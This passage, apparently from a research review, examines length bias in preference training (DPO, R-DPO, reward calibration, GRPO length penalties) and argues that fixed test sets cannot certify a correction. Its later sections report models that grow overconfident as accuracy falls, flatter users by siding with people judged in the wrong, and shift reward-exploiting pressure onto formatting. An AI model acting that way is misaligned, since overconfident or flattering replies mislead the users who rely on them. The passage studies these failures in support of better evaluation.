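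A later test by Bu and colleagues (2025), also in RLHF, had worse results. After balancing, the policy's replies averaged 125 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's 198, and GPT-4o preferred them in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 45%. Balancing discards data and removes the link between length and quality on prompts that need a long answer. Bu and colleagues' method still rewards length when a prompt calls for it. The policy trained with it won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%, and its replies averaged 228 tokens to the ordinary policy's 261.

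When a reward model supplies the labels, a developer can correct its scores before choosing the pairs. Post-hoc reward calibration, a method from 2025, estimates how the scores rise with length and subtracts that trend. Using the corrected scores instead of the original ones for DPO raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points on two versions of Llama 3 8B and about 7 points on two versions of Gemma 2 9B.

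The calibration can look more successful than it is. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. Across all prompts on AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter replies after calibration, and three of them had a stronger correlation with length than before. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for DPO, because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt. Length-controlled win rates fell for two of the five models and rose for two.

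Other methods train the reward model on altered examples so that it relies less on superficial features. RRM, from 2025, pairs replies with other prompts, which stops features unrelated to the prompt from predicting the label. With Gemma 2 9B, it raised the length-controlled win rate after DPO from 33.5% to 52.5% and shortened the replies. CROME, from 2026, uses a language model to write altered versions of replies. After three rounds of DPO, the model trained with CROME had a win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for one trained with an uncorrected reward model, and its replies were about 4% shorter. Neither result included an uncertainty estimate, and each used one version of Gemma 2 9B.

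### Pairs with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a developer can check which reply is correct, so the labels do not depend on how much an annotator likes long answers. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used such checks in *SteadyThought* to shorten the working that reasoning models write before they answer. These models often find a promising approach early and then abandon it for another.

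They first split each solution wherever the model changed approach. They then had the model continue from the end of a segment with words such as "wait" and "however" suppressed, which kept it to the same approach. If this continuation reached the correct answer, it became the chosen reply, and what the model had originally written after that point became the rejected reply. They trained with a loss like SimPO's. The table gives the changes from the original models. The overall figures are averages over three mathematics tests and one programming test, although all the training problems were mathematical.

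| Model | Tokens, overall | Accuracy, overall | Tokens, programming | Accuracy, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −30.0% | +1.9 points | −23.8% | +2.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −34.5% | +4.0 points | −20.8% | +11.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −19.3% | +2.3 points | −21.0% | +4.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −20.4% | +2.9 points | −15.9% | +3.3 points |

All four models wrote less and answered more accurately, including on a subject absent from the training data. The results fit the earlier calculation that averaging does not stop a policy from learning about length from the labels. But the labels taught the models to persist with an approach as well as to be brief. Peng and colleagues also compared their method only with the original models and with methods that change how a model generates text. A comparison with DPO on the same pairs would show how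 much the loss contributed.

A developer could also state the desired length in the prompt and have a program label the reply that complies as preferred. This could teach a model to obey a limit, but it would not settle how long a reply should be when the user gives no limit. In the closest experiment, Tsymboi and colleagues trained a model with DPO on explicit constraints, including length limits, but the training did not help the model follow them.

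### Whether another feature takes length's place

Ferrara and colleagues also ran R-DPO at an α of 0.02, which they describe as its published strength. The Qwen model's replies fell to 138 tokens, less than half the length of the untrained reference's, and the reward model rated them lower than the reference's. On pairs that differed in length, the implicit reward correctly predicted 28.7% of the labels, close to the 27% from always preferring the shorter reply. The share of replies with Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% after DPO. They conclude that the pressure DPO had put on length had moved to formatting.

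This is weak evidence for such a shift, because it comes from a single run that had already failed and the Markdown figure is reweighted to match the reference's distribution of lengths. A policy that averages 138 tokens writes few long replies, so those few count heavily in the reweighted figure. At an α of 0.005, the Markdown share was 63% for Qwen and 57% for Llama, about the same as after DPO. A moderate length penalty did not produce a clear increase in formatting.

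In a second experiment, Ferrara and colleagues planted the biases themselves. They signed UltraFeedback replies with first names that published lists associate with a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured women's names and names associated with Black people. The Qwen reference model used each group of names about equally. DPO raised the probability of a woman's name to 96% and of a name associated with Black people to 99%. BA-DPO reduced these to 55% and 61% when it corrected for both attributes, but correcting for gender alone left them at 84% and 99%. The uncorrected racial bias kept much of the gender bias in place, because the policy still concentrated on Black women's names. The experiment shows that an undeclared bias survives, but it could not show whether such a bias would grow, because the racial bias was already near its maximum under DPO.

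The clearest case of a new problem comes from reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each reply relative to others for the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
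| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not fall, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, because expressing doubt takes words, and that reward models then score the shorter replies as more confident.

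Stated confidence increased little compared with the 15-point drop in accuracy. Some of that drop may have come directly from brevity, if the model left out working that had helped it recall the answer. In that case, the penalty was too strong, and the pressure had not necessarily moved to confidence. R-DPO penalises length in the same way at the ideal optimum, so a similar effect could occur in DPO, but this experiment does not show this.

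A penalty on length could also favour other features, such as flattery. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. However, the GRPO models showed no significant change on a test of flattery.

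### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a correction

Developers often check a correction on a fixed set of replies, for instance by measuring whether the corrected reward still correlates with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can show whether the correction will improve the trained policy. The policy generates its own replies, and their features may be related to one another differently than in the test set.

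Their proof uses a reward that adds up three features, which can be called length, confidence and quality. Only quality has real value, and the correction removes length from the reward. Suppose that the starting model's replies follow a normal distribution in which each feature has a variance of 1. The optimal policy then shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes each average by

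−(correlation of the feature with length) / β

The table applies this to four starting models, with β set to 1. The proof holds for a range of small values in place of the 0.1 in the third row.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but confidence shifts |
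| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four cases differ only in the starting model. The reward, the correction and the test set are the same, so every score computed on the test set is the same too, even if the test includes each reply's true quality. If the test replies come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can partly avoid the problem by reweighting those replies to resemble the trained policy's. This becomes unreliable when the policy favours replies that the starting model rarely writes.

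The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, but not how often it does. The definition of substitution is broad, because it counts any shift in another superficial feature when quality does not improve. In the third row, for example, the shift is a fall in confidence, which few people would call a new bias. Confidence would rise instead if longer replies tended to be less confident, as the explanation of the GRPO result assumes.

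BA-DPO's held-out gap may have the same problem, since it is measured on existing replies. The lengths, Markdown shares and reward-model scores that Ferrara and colleagues report are better evidence of what changed, because they come from the policy's own replies.

### The survey of 30 methods

None of the 30 works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey reports enough to certify a correction by their standard. Five show quality falling in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the survey's own retests. Twelve report better replies from the trained policy but do not measure enough other features to rule out a shift. The remaining 13, including SimPO and SamPO, do not separate the correction's effect on quality from the effects of other changes. Many of these methods may still work, since missing evidence does not show that they fail.

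R-DPO is among the five. At a beta of 0.05, its win rate on the Reddit summaries fell from about 56% to 45% and 44% at the two penalty strengths that Park and colleagues tested. They called the change statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. With 256 prompts, a fall of 11 points is about 2.5 times its sampling error, which supports their estimate, although each setting had only one training run. Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested R-DPO on a much larger model, Llama 2 70B. The model's replies became shorter, but its length-controlled win rate stayed flat or fell.

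### What to measure on the policy's own replies

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 uses the policy's own replies, so the proof about fixed test sets does not apply to it. But it measures quality only roughly and does not show whether confidence, flattery or formatting has changed.

The length-controlled win rate also still depends on how much the model writes. In Dubois and colleagues' test, prompting the same model for brief or detailed answers changed this score by almost 10 points, more than SimPO's original lead over DPO. A correction that changes the length of a model's answers could therefore move the score by several points without changing its capabilities.

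The regression may also be less reliable when a model's replies are consistently shorter than the baseline's. It estimates the effect of length from how the length difference varies between instructions. If that difference is nearly constant, the regression cannot separate the effect of length from the model's overall quality, and the penalty on the length coefficient leaves more of the effect in the quality term.

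Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) before and after a correction, and repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting models. The right comparison for a corrected version of DPO is ordinary DPO from the same starting model, because a comparison with the SFT model would mix the effect of the correction with that of preference training. Open-ended questions with known answers are particularly useful, since they show whether confidence still matches accuracy and would have revealed the drop that did not show up on MMLU.

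Such a test can rule out shifts only in the features it measures. Average length can also stay the same when a policy cuts some replies too short and pads others, so developers would also need to look at the spread of lengths and how many replies reach the token limit.
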